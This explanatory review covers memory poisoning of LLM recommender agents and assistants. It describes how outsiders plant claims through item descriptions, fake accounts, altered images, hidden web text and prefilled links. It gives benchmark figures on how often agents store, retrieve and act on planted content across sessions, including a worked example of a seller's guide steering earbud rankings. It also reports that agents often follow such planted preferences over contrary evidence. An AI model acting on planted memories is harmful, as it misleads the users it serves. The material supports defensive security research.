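# How long planted content persists in the memory of recommender agents, and how it spreads between users

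## What does a recommender agent remember, and how does planted content get in?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service or the products in a shop. A recommender agent does this with a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. Its memory is a set of written notes on its users, and sometimes on its items, which it consults before each recommendation and revises afterwards.

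Much of what goes into the notes comes from outsiders, through product descriptions, web pages and the behaviour of other accounts. An outsider can therefore try to insert a false or self-serving statement. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Planted content is any claim or instruction that an outsider gets the system to store in order to change later recommendations. The harm it does depends on how long it keeps affecting recommendations and whether it reaches people who never had contact with the person who planted it.

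### From learned numbers to written notes

An older recommender represents each user and each item as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A scoring function uses a user's vector and an item's vector to estimate how much the user would like the item. Training goes through the purchase records many times, adjusting the numbers until the items people chose score higher than the items they didn't. Users who behave alike end up with similar vectors, so one person's purchases help predict another's. This method is called collaborative filtering. A shopper's vector may lean heavily towards one headphone brand, but the numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and the system contains no written record of the preference.

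*AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the vectors with text. Each user and each item has a short description in plain English, and the system learns only by rewriting these descriptions, while the language model itself never changes. In one worked example, a CD buyer's description mentioned guitar-driven rock and dance pop. The simulated buyer chose a Prince compilation over *Highway to Hell*, which the real customer had bought. The system marked the choice as wrong and prompted the model to revise the description. The new version kept the guitar rock, added classic rock, and listed pop as a dislike.

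Many recommenders use a language model without any of this. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, distinguish systems that answer a prompt using little beyond the current conversation from agentic ones, which observe, reason, sometimes plan, act, and then update a stored profile or memory. They found about 30 papers on agentic recommendation from 2024 and about 90 from 2025. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) treats memory as central to such systems. Agents need it in practice because people's histories are long. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) points out that agents working from raw records have to cut them short, and then a recent accidental click can outweigh a long-standing taste. Retraining the model each time someone's taste changes costs too much.

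In *When Memory Takes Gradients*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that text memory needs another call to the language model for every new interaction, and that a few sentences hold only the preferences they name, whereas vectors hold degrees of similarity across a whole catalogue. Their agent goes back to using vectors, of 64 numbers each, as its main memory and keeps a short text profile beside them. It matched or beat the strongest text-memory rival on 19 of 20 measures. Text memory is therefore the usual design at the moment but not a necessary one, and findings about planted sentences apply only to the text profile of a hybrid like this one.

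The move to text also changes what an attacker has to produce. Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virus Cascade* that a fake signal in an older recommender has to survive training, which dilutes it among other users' data, whereas in a written memory it only has to pass for a plausible user preference. That seems right about the mechanism, but older systems were not safe either. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Get the Agents Drunk* that fake user profiles have poisoned them effectively too.

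### The memory cycle

A session is one conversation or task. It begins with a fresh context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time, so nothing from earlier sessions is present unless the system loads it from memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memory in general-purpose agents, describe the cycle in a notation that serves for recommenders as well. Let $M_t$ be the whole content of memory once session $t$ is over, with $M_0$ empty. When a request arrives, the system first selects stored entries that bear on it:

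$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, \text{request})$$

The agent then acts with the retrieved context $c_t$ placed in front of the request. It may ask a question, search the catalogue or rank candidates. When the session ends, the system writes:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \text{session } t)$$

$\rho$ is any retrieval method and $U$ is any update method. Retrieval reads the memory as the previous session left it, so a claim that enters during session 5 can first affect the agent through memory in session 6. The claim may also affect session 5 directly, because it is in the context window. That would be ordinary prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was only meant to read as an instruction. Without memory, the effect would end with the session.

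The simplest $U$ adds new entries and never removes old ones. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a study of general assistants, uses this model. According to Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a well-designed update also summarizes, merges duplicates, scores entries by priority, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. For example, three separate notes that a user corrected a date format may become a single stored preference for writing the day before the month. Du also describes a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and those entries shape its next decisions, so one bad write can affect many later steps.

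Systems also differ in what writes to memory. In some assistants, the model itself saves a note during the conversation by calling a memory tool. In others, such as those that use the open-source memory software Mem0, a separate process extracts whatever it rates as worth keeping from the exchange. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues left everything the system had retrieved from memory for a session out of the record that goes to $U$, to stop old entries from being written back repeatedly. A product without this precaution might duplicate planted content more readily than their results indicate.

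For a recommender, the action in the middle of the cycle is a ranking. In the notation of Hao and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$R_u = f_{\text{LLM}}(M_u;\ \{M_c\};\ \Omega)$$

where $R_u$ is the ranked list for user $u$, $M_u$ the memory kept about that user, $\{M_c\}$ the memories of the candidate items, and $\Omega$ any further context, such as recent purchases. A planted claim can therefore push an item up from either side, as something on record about the shopper or as something on record about the product.

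Even closely related systems differ in how much of the memory enters this formula. Hao and colleagues tested three. AgentCF reads the user's current description and the candidates' memories. A variant called AgentRAG also searches the user's older preference notes, using the candidates' memories as search terms, so the text attached to a product affects which notes are retrieved. AgentSEQ adds the memories of items from the user's history.

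### Three places where memory sits

A **user memory** describes one person's tastes and history. In AgentCF it consists of a short-term memory, which is a single current description that the model always reads, and a long-term pool of earlier versions. Each time the model rewrites the description, the old version goes into the pool, and the system can retrieve it later. A claim that drops out of the current description may therefore still be in the pool. Simpler agents keep one fixed profile per person.

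An **item memory** describes one product and the people who liked it. It starts from a title and a category, and after each purchase the system may add what it has learned about the buyer. For example, the system added to the entry for *Highway to Hell* that the album suits fans of energetic guitar music. AgentCF keeps only one text per item, on the grounds that items change less than people do. Collaborative reflection is the step that updates the user's memory and the item's memory together after an interaction. Some recommenders update only the user's memory, so the item's memory stays a fixed profile.

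A **shared memory** is a store that the system writes from several users' activity and reads when serving any of them. Chen and colleagues describe MemRec, which draws on the tastes of neighbouring users and passes memory updates along the network of users and the items they interacted with. *From Atom to Community* (2026) lists MemRec among several recent attempts to make isolated memories collaborative. An item memory is a little like a shared memory, since it is filled from some users' behaviour and read when serving others, but the agent uses it only when considering that item.

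### Five ways in

| Route | Who controls it | Memory it reaches first | Where researchers have studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited item description | The seller | Item memory, or the fixed item profile | Recommender agents |
| A few fake users | Whoever opens the accounts | The fake accounts' own user memories, and the memories of items they touch | Recommender agents |
| Uploaded image | Any ordinary account holder | The uploader's own memory, or that of a user who meets the image in shared content | Recommender agents |
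| Web page or document the agent reads | Its publisher or sender | User memory of the person whose agent reads it | General assistants and agents |
| Link that opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt | Whoever publishes the link | User memory of the person who clicks | Deployed assistants |

None of the five requires access to the memory store. The item description is probably the cheapest, because sellers already write their own product texts and don't have to pay for fake reviews. The attack in *Get the Agents Drunk* edits the item description and is partly designed to keep the item's memory from updating properly afterwards, so that later interactions do less to weaken the planted text.

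Fake users work less directly. The system builds a fake account's memory from clicks and purchases, as it does for a real account, and the attacker cannot see the result. Anything the account contributes reaches real users through the items it interacted with. Hao and colleagues limited this route in their experiments. By default, the attacker controlled fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of genuine users (five for 100 users), and each account made at most six interactions. The researchers also barred the attacker from posting reviews, so that any effect had to come from the edited description and the system's own updates.

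Some agents store images as well as text. In *Visual Inception* (2026), the attacker uploads an altered image as a normal user would, to steer what the agent plans in later interactions. The attack succeeded in 68.8% of cases on average against image-reading models the attacker had not tuned the image for, and in 81.2% against models the attacker had tuned it for. The rest of the memory was kept fixed in both tests, so they did not measure whether the image would persist in a memory that keeps growing and changing.

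The evidence on web pages and documents comes from general assistants, and the results vary widely between models. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether the assistant stored a fabricated memory about its user. The rate reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fabrication in only 15 of the 200 cases that concerned tool use and other actions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) found that agents retained instructions from web content, including images of pages, and acted on them after the original page was gone. Agents retained and followed planted material more often when it was relevant to the task at hand. This helps advertisers, because a claim about headphones naturally appears while someone is shopping for headphones.

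A single click on a prefilled link can plant content in an assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons whose web address contains a hidden request for the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source.

### The headphone seller

Suppose a company sells headphones under brand N and publishes a buying guide. A shopper asks her agent to read the guide and compare a few models. The page contains hidden text meant for the agent, and at the end of the session the update $U$ adds the line "this user trusts brand N for audio" to her user memory, though she never said so. Weeks later she asks for earbuds for running, $\rho$ selects the line because it concerns audio, and brand N's earbuds move to the top of the list. By then the guide is no longer in the context window, and the agent sees only what looks like a fact about its user. Pulipaka and colleagues give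 almost the same example with a brand of drinks.

The scheme can fail at several points. For one, the memory system may never store the line. When Yang and colleagues planted plain, unoptimized text in the five memory systems that *MemoryDojo* covers, Mem0 stored some version of it in 60.75% of runs, and the other four did so in more than 97%. They suspect that Mem0 loses part of the text because it extracts separate facts from a session.

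The system may also store the line and later evict it to save space. But Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that rules which keep whatever the agent used recently or often may preserve a planted entry and discard a genuine one. A line that comes up at every audio purchase would rank highly under such rules.

The line may stay in memory without being retrieved, as it should if she asks for a tent. Retrieval can also miss it for technical reasons. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returns short extracted facts, which left that text out. Across all later tasks in the same experiment, planted content was retrieved in 33% of cases with Graphiti and 90% with another system, A-MEM.

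An agent may retrieve planted content and ignore it. With four of the five systems, agents carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of the tasks in which they retrieved planted content, and with Mem0 in 14%. With Graphiti, agents retrieved planted content in 33.43% of later tasks and acted on it in 23.21% of those, so 7.76% of later tasks were affected. These agents were doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, not recommending products. Ranking one brand of earbuds above another departs less from the user's request than taking an action nobody asked for, so shopping agents might well act on the planted content they retrieve more often.

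Finally, the shopper may notice the error and correct the agent. If $U$ resolves contradictions, it could replace the claim with the correction. If it only adds entries, both would stay in memory, and which of them the model sees would depend on each later retrieval.

The claim can also lead to new memories. If she buys the earbuds, an agent that reflects on past interactions might record that she values dependable audio brands, especially N. This preference is much harder to recognize as planted because it rests on a real purchase. If the system keeps item memories, it may also add to the earbuds' entry, after the same purchase, that they suit buyers who want a brand they can trust. The agent then uses that entry when it ranks earbuds for the next person, who never saw the guide.

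Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the system retrieves the original entry in later sessions. They call it propagation when planted content appears in new entries, or in old ones that the system has rewritten to include it. They tell the two apart by comparing the memory just before and just after the session in which the content entered. The line about the shopper can persist for as long as her user memory holds it, but because it is a statement about her, it has to change form before it can affect anyone else. It has no obvious way to do that in a recommender that updates only user memories and keeps each one private. A seller who edits the description of the earbuds starts on the item side, so the planted content can reach other shoppers without passing through her memory.

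## For how many sessions does planted content keep influencing recommendations?

In one experiment, a general-purpose agent still carried out planted instructions more than 30 sessions after reading them. Its memory system could load the same notes into the model's context at the start of every session. The closest experiment on recommender agents measures how often a planted memory works but gives little information about how long it lasts. An estimate for recommenders therefore has to start from the conditions planted content must meet to keep influencing recommendations.

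Take the line "this user trusts brand N for audio", $k$ sessions after the agent stored it. For the line to move brand N's earbuds up the list in that session, the memory must still contain it, retrieval must select it, and the agent must act on it:

$$P(\text{influence}_k) = P(\text{stored}_k) \times P(\text{retrieved}_k \mid \text{stored}_k) \times P(\text{acted on}_k \mid \text{retrieved}_k)$$

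These probabilities can change at different speeds. Retrieval depends on the request, so the line may have no effect during ten sessions about camping gear, then influence recommendations again when the shopper asks for a speaker. A few unaffected recommendation lists are therefore poor evidence that the memory is clean. The probability that the agent acts on the line depends heavily on the model, so it could change suddenly if the operator switches models.

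The following numbers are invented, to show how decay would work. Suppose a stored entry has a 95% chance of surviving each session. The chance that it is still there after $k$ sessions is $0.95^k$, which falls to one half at

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5$$

If a planted entry has a 95% chance of surviving each session, its half-life in memory is about 13.5 sessions. The half-life would be about 69 sessions with 99% survival and about three with 80%. At 95%, the entry would remain in memory for 19 later sessions on average ($0.95/0.05$). If retrieval selected it in half of those sessions and the agent acted on it in a quarter of those, it would influence recommendations in about 2.4 sessions.

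Real memories are unlikely to lose entries at a constant rate. A store that only adds entries never loses any, and a system that periodically condenses its memory may drop a planted entry in one step or keep it in a new form.

### Measuring each condition separately

Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark, MemoryDojo, to track planted text through each of these conditions. It contains 155 trajectories, or sequences of tasks that share one memory, with one task per session. In 93 of them, all the tasks belong to one domain and the sequence lasts 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix domains and last 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences after loading the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation.

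The four domains are office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with no shopping. The attack closest to a recommendation is in travel, where the attacker wants the agent to speak well of a particular hotel. In banking, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to the attacker's account. The attacker plants the text once, at the end of a tool's output, usually in the first session, and does nothing after that.

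Insertion success is the share of runs in which the memory contains planted content just after that session. A language model judges this, counting a word-for-word copy, a rewording that keeps the instruction, or a fragment of the meaning. Retrieval success is the share of later tasks in which the retrieved text includes planted content. Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Reach given retrieval is the same share among only the tasks where the system retrieved planted content. Run-level reach is the share of whole trajectories in which the attack worked at least once after the first contact.

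The measures fit together. Let $N$ be the number of later tasks over all runs. For each task, let $u = 1$ if the system retrieved planted content and $z = 1$ if the agent fulfilled the attacker's aim. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum uz}{N}}_{\text{later-task reach}} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum u}{N}}_{\text{retrieval}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum uz}{\sum u}}_{\text{reach given retrieval}}$$

With the A-MEM memory system and ordinary planted text, retrieval was 89.84% and reach given retrieval was 23.39%. Their product is 21.0%, which matches the later-task reach that Yang and colleagues report. This product equals later-task reach only if agents never fulfil the aim without retrieving planted content. That assumption is safe when the aim is a transfer to a stranger's account, but not when it is to promote a popular brand of earbuds, which an agent may recommend anyway.

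Retrieval success depends on both storage and selection, so a low figure may mean that the system no longer holds the entry or that the search did not select it. For each task with planted content in the retrieved text, the benchmark also records whether that content came from the original entry only (persistence), from later copies only (propagation), or from both.

### One planted observation, five memory systems

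The memory systems differ mainly in what they keep and how they search it. A-MEM stores each session as a note and links related notes. Graphiti builds a network of entities and the relations between them. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora stores facts linked to the full session they came from. Letta has searchable archives and a small "core" memory that it includes in every session.

The table gives results for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. In each cell, the first percentage is for ordinary planted text and the second is for optimized text, which another model revised over several rounds to work well with that memory system.

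| Memory system | Stored after first contact | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 23.4 / 47.1 | 21.0 / 44.0 | 45.7 / 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100.0 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 23.2 / 30.4 | 7.8 / 9.3 | 24.7 / 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 23.6 / 64.1 | 15.3 / 46.3 | 16.7 / 50.5 |
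| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 13.9 / 29.3 | 7.9 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 23.7 / 32.1 | 20.4 / 29.8 | 38.7 / 66.7 |

Ordinary text affects nearly the same share of tasks in Graphiti and Mem0, although it mostly fails at retrieval in Graphiti and at storage in Mem0. Dividing Mem0's retrieval rate by its insertion rate gives about 93%, so text that gets past the extraction step is retrieved nearly every time. This estimate is rough because long runs count for more in the retrieval rate. For a seller facing a memory like Mem0's, the main difficulty is getting text stored.

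The last two columns also show how consistently the attack worked within a run. With Letta, it affected 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of tasks, so where it worked at all, it worked in almost every later task. With A-MEM, it affected nearly half of the runs but only about a fifth of the tasks. An affected shopper using Letta would see the planted brand come first almost every time, whereas one using A-MEM would see it unusually often, which would probably be harder to notice.

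Optimizing the planted text mostly made the agent more likely to act on what it retrieved, but it also changed when the attack was most effective. On all five systems, ordinary text was more effective in the session where the agent first read it than in later ones. With optimized text and A-MEM, the agent fulfilled the attacker's aim in 19.35% of first sessions and 44.01% of later tasks. A security test that stops after the first session would miss most of the effect.

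The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of memory system. Yang and colleagues reused the same optimized texts with three other models. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the system retrieved planted content in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. With Graphiti and GPT-5.4-mini, the system retrieved it in 38.08% of later tasks, and reach was 0.28%. Counting the poisoned entries in a store would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many recommendations they change.

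Most of the influence came through the original entry. For ordinary text, the agent retrieved the original in 92% to 99% of the tasks where it retrieved any planted content, and only later copies in the rest. Optimized text produced more copies, and with A-MEM the agent retrieved a copy, with or without the original, in 63% of these tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that several memories with the same message can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

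### Longer gaps and fuller memories

The mixed-domain trajectories are the best evidence on duration because they are the longest. Yang and colleagues grouped the later tasks into four bands by how many sessions after the planted text they came, from the first 10 sessions to 31 and beyond. Later-task reach fell with distance for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, and retrieval also fell for most of these systems. For Letta, reach stayed near 15% and retrieval stayed above 50% in all four bands.

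Letta's core memory explains the difference. The other four systems have to find the planted text again for each request, and it competes with everything stored since. Letta adds its core notes to the context without a search, and they do not count against the limit on search results. Planted text in a core note therefore stays in the context until something rewrites the note, however many sessions pass. In one run, an instruction the agent read in session 1 was in a core note by the end of that session and was still the first item in the retrieved memory before session 20.

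Only six of the 31 trajectories are long enough to reach the furthest band, and each was run once for each of the attacker's four aims. The nearest band includes all 31, many of them short, so comparing the bands partly means comparing different sets of tasks. A number of sessions also doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Sixty sessions could span a busy week for an office assistant or several years of headphone purchases.

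Reach also depended on whether the later task was in the attacker's domain. With A-MEM, retrieval fell from 81.97% inside the domain to 66.00% outside it, while reach given retrieval fell from 27.26% to 5.37%. Outside the domain, the agent often retrieved the planted text but ignored it as irrelevant. Nearly every request to a recommender asks for a recommendation, so the in-domain figures are probably more applicable, at least for requests in the same product category.

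Yang and colleagues do not say whether the mixed-domain runs used ordinary or optimized text, but the results suggest optimized text. Letta's reach given retrieval was 65.87% inside the attacker's domain, close to the 64.1% for optimized text in the table and far from the 23.6% for ordinary text. If the runs did use optimized text, a seller who writes an ordinary sentence into a buying guide should expect less than Letta's steady 15%.

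A second, less demanding test of always-loaded memory also found no decay. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that keep a memory file and load all of it into the model's instructions at the start of each session. After planting text, they ran five more sessions, each with a fresh agent. GPT-5.4 carried out 8.3% of the memory attacks in each session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alternated between 16.7% and 22.2%, and Qwen3-235B went from 44.4% in the first session to 41.7% in the fifth. But every session used the same request, with no other tasks in between, so the file had no occasion to change, and the five sessions are closer to repeats of one test than to a test of how long planted text lasts as memory changes.

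In one variant, Xu and colleagues told three of the models that they could inspect the memory file and edit anything suspicious, but none of them changed or deleted an entry in any later session. GLM-5 acted on fewer than half of the memory attacks it had stored, because it asked the user to confirm before sending data to an unfamiliar address. That kind of check would not stop an agent from ranking brand N first, because doing so doesn't send data anywhere.

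An always-loaded memory helps planted text persist only if the text gets into it. Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed-domain trajectories with memories that already held 38 to 62 sessions of harmless conversation, and planted the text afterwards. Letta still stored it in 95.97% of runs, but retrieval dropped from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the agent never acted on it. They attribute this to existing memories influencing what the system promotes to core memory and how it summarizes new material. In most runs, the planted text apparently stayed in the archives, where it competed with other entries in searches.

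This is a conjecture, but another of their results supports it. When they planted optimized text halfway through the single-domain trajectories instead of at the start, Letta's later-task reach fell from 46.26% to 6.65%. Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

Later-task reach did not fall to zero in the other four systems after the long history. It dropped from 8.24% to 4.66% with A-MEM and from 8.44% to 5.32% with Memora. The attack still worked at least once in 45.16% of Memora runs. Even when the rate per session is low, the chance of at least one successful attack grows the more often someone uses an assistant.

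Recommenders have always-loaded notes too, such as AgentCF's current description of each user. If such a description behaves like Letta's core memory, a claim planted in a new customer's first sessions could last much longer than one planted in the profile of a customer with years of purchases. This is uncertain because the harmless conversations in MemoryDojo had little to do with the later tasks, whereas a shopper's history is about shopping. AgentCF also rewrites its description in response to new interactions, so how long a planted claim lasts depends on whether each rewrite keeps it.

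At the end of each run with a long history, Yang and colleagues asked a question that depended on the old conversations. In one case, a user who had earlier talked about nature and true-crime documentaries asked for something to watch. Poisoning lowered accuracy on these questions with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. Planted text about an email or a bank transfer can therefore make an agent worse at remembering what its user likes, even when the text doesn't promote anything.

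### A planted image in a mock shop

*Visual Inception* tested a recommender agent in 500 simulated shopping sessions, 300 on interior design and 200 on travel planning. The agent stored images and retrieved the five most relevant entries for each request. In a typical case, the attacker hides a signal for one furniture brand in a living-room photo, and the user later asks for a desk.

The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. A recommendation counted as a match if an automatic measure found its text similar enough to the goal, so a similar product could count. The rate was 82.3% for matches that the paper attributes to the planted image. In 78.3% of those attributed cases, the agent's written reasoning mentioned ideas that came from the image and not from the request. Human judges reviewed 500 cases and attributed the result to the memory in 78.1% of them. The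 success rates are well above MemoryDojo's later-task reach, which peaked at 48.66% across its domains. The attacker had tuned the image to be retrieved for likely future requests, and recommending a particular desk to someone who wants a desk is a small departure from the task.

The paper reports no results by number of sessions, though it describes the planted image as a sleeper that lies dormant, activates and then persists. Its measure of "hijack depth" averaged 4.2 conversation turns.

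The paper tests something like ageing in only one protocol, which added noise and memory turnover. The only result it gives for this protocol is a 65.7% success rate for an image tuned on one image-reading model and tested on another. It reports the same figure for the same pair of models with a fixed memory, so either turnover had no effect or the paper describes one measurement in two ways. The paper doesn't give the rate of turnover, so a half-life can't be calculated in either case.

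There are two hints that the influence would weaken over time. Larger memory banks appeared to dilute the attack, though the paper gives no figures for this. The attack also succeeded less often when the user's later requests overlapped less with the ones the attacker had prepared for, falling from 82.3% at full overlap to 61.2% at 30% overlap. As a shopper's interests change, the overlap should shrink, and a planted image would lose influence even if it stayed in memory.

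### What would the agent have recommended anyway?

A high hit rate is weak evidence of influence if the agent would often have chosen the same product without the planted memory. *Visual Inception* partly addresses this by rerunning requests with the planted image removed. Removing a single planted image lowered the hit rate by 75.4 percentage points. If the starting point was the headline 85.1%, the agent still hit the target in nearly 10% of cases without the image. That is more than the 2.8 points the paper leaves unattributed, so the true effect, though large either way, may be closer to 75 points than to 82.

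The problem can be far worse for well-known brands. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants 2,070 questions about ten topics, such as running shoes, laptops, hotel chains and universities. Each question went into a new chat with no history, so memory could not have affected the answers. For each topic, the researchers identified the brand or other entity that each assistant named most often and counted how many answers listed it among the first five recommendations. The average was 71.2% of answers for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 75.9% for GPT-4o and 70.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

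For smartphones, GPT-4o named Samsung in 97.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3 named it in all of its answers. An experimenter who planted a preference for Samsung and then counted recommendations would report near-total success even if the planted line had no effect. The preferences were also stable. When Rienecker and colleagues repeated the questions five times, the laptop brand rankings correlated above 0.95 between rounds. An experimenter who asked the same question after 5, 20 and 60 sessions would therefore see an apparently lasting effect even if the agent's memory were empty.

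Rienecker and colleagues ran the audit in March 2025, and newer models may have different favourites. An agent that ranks a fixed list of candidates may also behave differently from a chatbot that answers an open question. Neither point removes the need for a control. A sound test would run a second, clean copy of each user through the same sessions and measure, at each distance $k$,

$$\text{effect}_k = P(\text{N recommended} \mid \text{planted}, k) - P(\text{N recommended} \mid \text{clean}, k)$$

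The clean copy has to go through all the sessions too, because the agent's ordinary recommendations change as it learns about the user. Promoting an obscure brand also helps, because planted content can add at most three percentage points if a brand already appears in 97% of answers.

### Does the agent follow a stored preference against the evidence?

Most of MemoryDojo's planted texts ask for an action unrelated to the user's request. In a recommender, the planted text is more likely to be a false fact about the user or the product. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared the two kinds in general-purpose agents across seven models and found that false information posed a greater overall risk than dormant instructions. They counted an attack only if it caused no harm in the session where the agent first read the text but did cause harm in a later one. In their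 main test, the harmful session came directly after the planting one, so they measured whether agents act on stored falsehoods but not how long those falsehoods last.

Facts about the products could still act as a safeguard. If the shopper's memory favours brand N but brand P's earbuds are clearly better for what she asked, a careful agent should recommend brand P. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general assistants do this. In one example, a user has a favourite laptop, but another model has better specifications and should rank higher. The preferences in the benchmark are the user's own, from earlier conversations, and were not planted.

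The results varied widely between models and memory systems. With the whole earlier conversation in context, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the preference against the evidence in 99.33% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 40.33%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell to 17.44% with A-MEM but rose to 98.00% with the memory product SuperMemory.

Some of these failures happen at retrieval, before the model sees the contrary evidence. With Qwen3-8B, the memory system LightMem retrieved the preference without the contrary evidence in 89% of cases, and the agent got none of those right. Even when A-MEM supplied both every time, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 25.91% of cases. A retrieval system that searches for what the user likes may be particularly prone to missing contrary evidence, since the request itself points towards preferences.

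In tasks where a preference should matter, such as recommendations and advice, agents used it correctly in 62% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the memory system. This range is probably a better guide to how often a recommender would act on a planted line like "this user trusts brand N for audio" than the 14% to 24% that Yang and colleagues found for ordinary planted instructions, because the agent has no obvious way to tell that the line is false. However, the genuine preferences emerged over several turns of conversation, and a single planted sentence might influence the agent less.

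Xiang and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. When the agent could see the full conversation, its accuracy on the conflict cases rose by 31.6 points. But the same instruction made it 13 to 21 points worse at personal recommendations across the settings they tried. A shop would be reluctant to accept that loss, because it keeps the memory in order to use people's preferences.

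They also tested whether the agent follows a user's new preference after it changes. Across the seven memory systems, Qwen3-8B used the outdated preference in 51% to 70% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 22% to 49%. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53.06% of the time when the system retrieved only the new preference, and 26.38% when it also retrieved the old one. A shopper who tells her agent that she has no loyalty to brand N may keep seeing its earbuds first for as long as the system retrieves the old line along with her correction.

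## Does summarizing a memory remove planted content or preserve it?

Many memory systems condense sessions, merge entries and discard what seems unimportant, so they would not keep the old line about brand N and the shopper's correction as separate entries for long. This rewriting removes most claims from outside sources, but it often makes those it keeps look like the user's own views. In a test of 49 combinations of language model and memory-writing instructions, the models left out 74% of the claims that the user had never endorsed, stored 18% in a form that implied more authority than the source had, and stored 8% with the source's limits intact.

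There are good reasons to expect either result. A summary has to be short, and a slogan from a buying guide is an obvious thing to cut when the shopper only asked to compare a few models. But a summary also tends to cut the words that show where a statement came from, such as "according to brand N's guide", because they take up space and seem to add little. Without those words, the agent may later treat the seller's claim as the shopper's preference.

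Summarizing a memory can remove planted content or preserve it, depending mainly on whether the planted claim resembles a preference, whether the system keeps a record of where the claim came from, and whether the attacker designed the text to survive rewriting. All the measurements come from assistants and other task-performing agents, so they apply to recommenders only by analogy.

### The headphone claim through four rewrites

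The texts in this table are invented. They follow the claim along a path on which it survives every step.

| Step | Text before | Stored text after |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The shopper asks for commuting headphones. The guide states: "People who care about sound trust brand N." | "User wants headphones for commuting. User trusts brand N for audio." |
| Merging | The note above, and a newer one: "User wants earbuds for running." | "User buys audio gear for commuting and running, and trusts brand N." |
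| Updating | The merged note, and a new remark from the shopper: "For running, I don't mind which brand." | "User buys audio gear for commuting and running, and trusts brand N, but is open to other brands for running." |
| Forgetting | The updated note, and the full record of the first session | The updated note only |

The model could have stopped the attack at extraction by leaving out the guide's line. It could also have stored "Brand N's guide claims that people who care about sound trust brand N". That note would be accurate, and an agent reading it later could discount it as advertising. Once the note attributes the trust to the shopper, later steps can't detect the mistake from its wording.

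Merging combines the planted claim with things the shopper really said. The merge might drop the brand to save space, but if it doesn't, removing the claim later means editing a sentence that is mostly true. The update then narrows the claim without removing it, because the shopper mentioned only running.

The damage from forgetting is the hardest to see. A rule that favours frequently used entries would keep the short note and drop the full transcript of the first session, which was the only evidence that the guide had made the claim.

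### How often the source disappears

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for a failure in which a system keeps a claim but erases the information about its source that limited how an agent may use it. The claim may be true. For example, a third party may correctly report that the user lives in Seattle, but only the user's own statement would permit the agent to update her profile.

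Let $p$ be a claim and $H$ the session in which it appeared. The label $\ell^*(p,H)$ records how much authority the claim really has, and $\Pi(\ell)$ is the set of uses that a label permits. If the system stores the claim as memory $m$, and the wording of $m$ implies the set of uses $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$, then the memory has too much authority when

$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell^*(p,H))$$

The stored text implies at least one use that its source does not permit. An agent may use the line in brand N's guide to report what the seller claims, but the stored text, "User trusts brand N for audio", also implies that the agent may favour brand N on the user's behalf.

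The benchmark has three labels. A statement by the user is "authorized", so the agent may act on it. A statement by the assistant is "attested", so the agent may cite it but may not infer from it what the user wants. Tool output, which would include a web page the agent reads, is "unendorsed" and serves only as background until the user approves it.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of sessions from 50 task conversations in airline, retail and telecom settings. Both sessions in a pair contain the same claim, made by the user in one and by another source in the other. One of the seven kinds of pair tests whether an outside suggestion turns into a user preference, as in the headphone example. Seven language models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. The adaptations ran in a common test format, so the results apply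 to those systems' writing instructions, not the full products.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with the "classic" Mem0 instructions, avoided it by storing none of the 350 claims that the user had not made.

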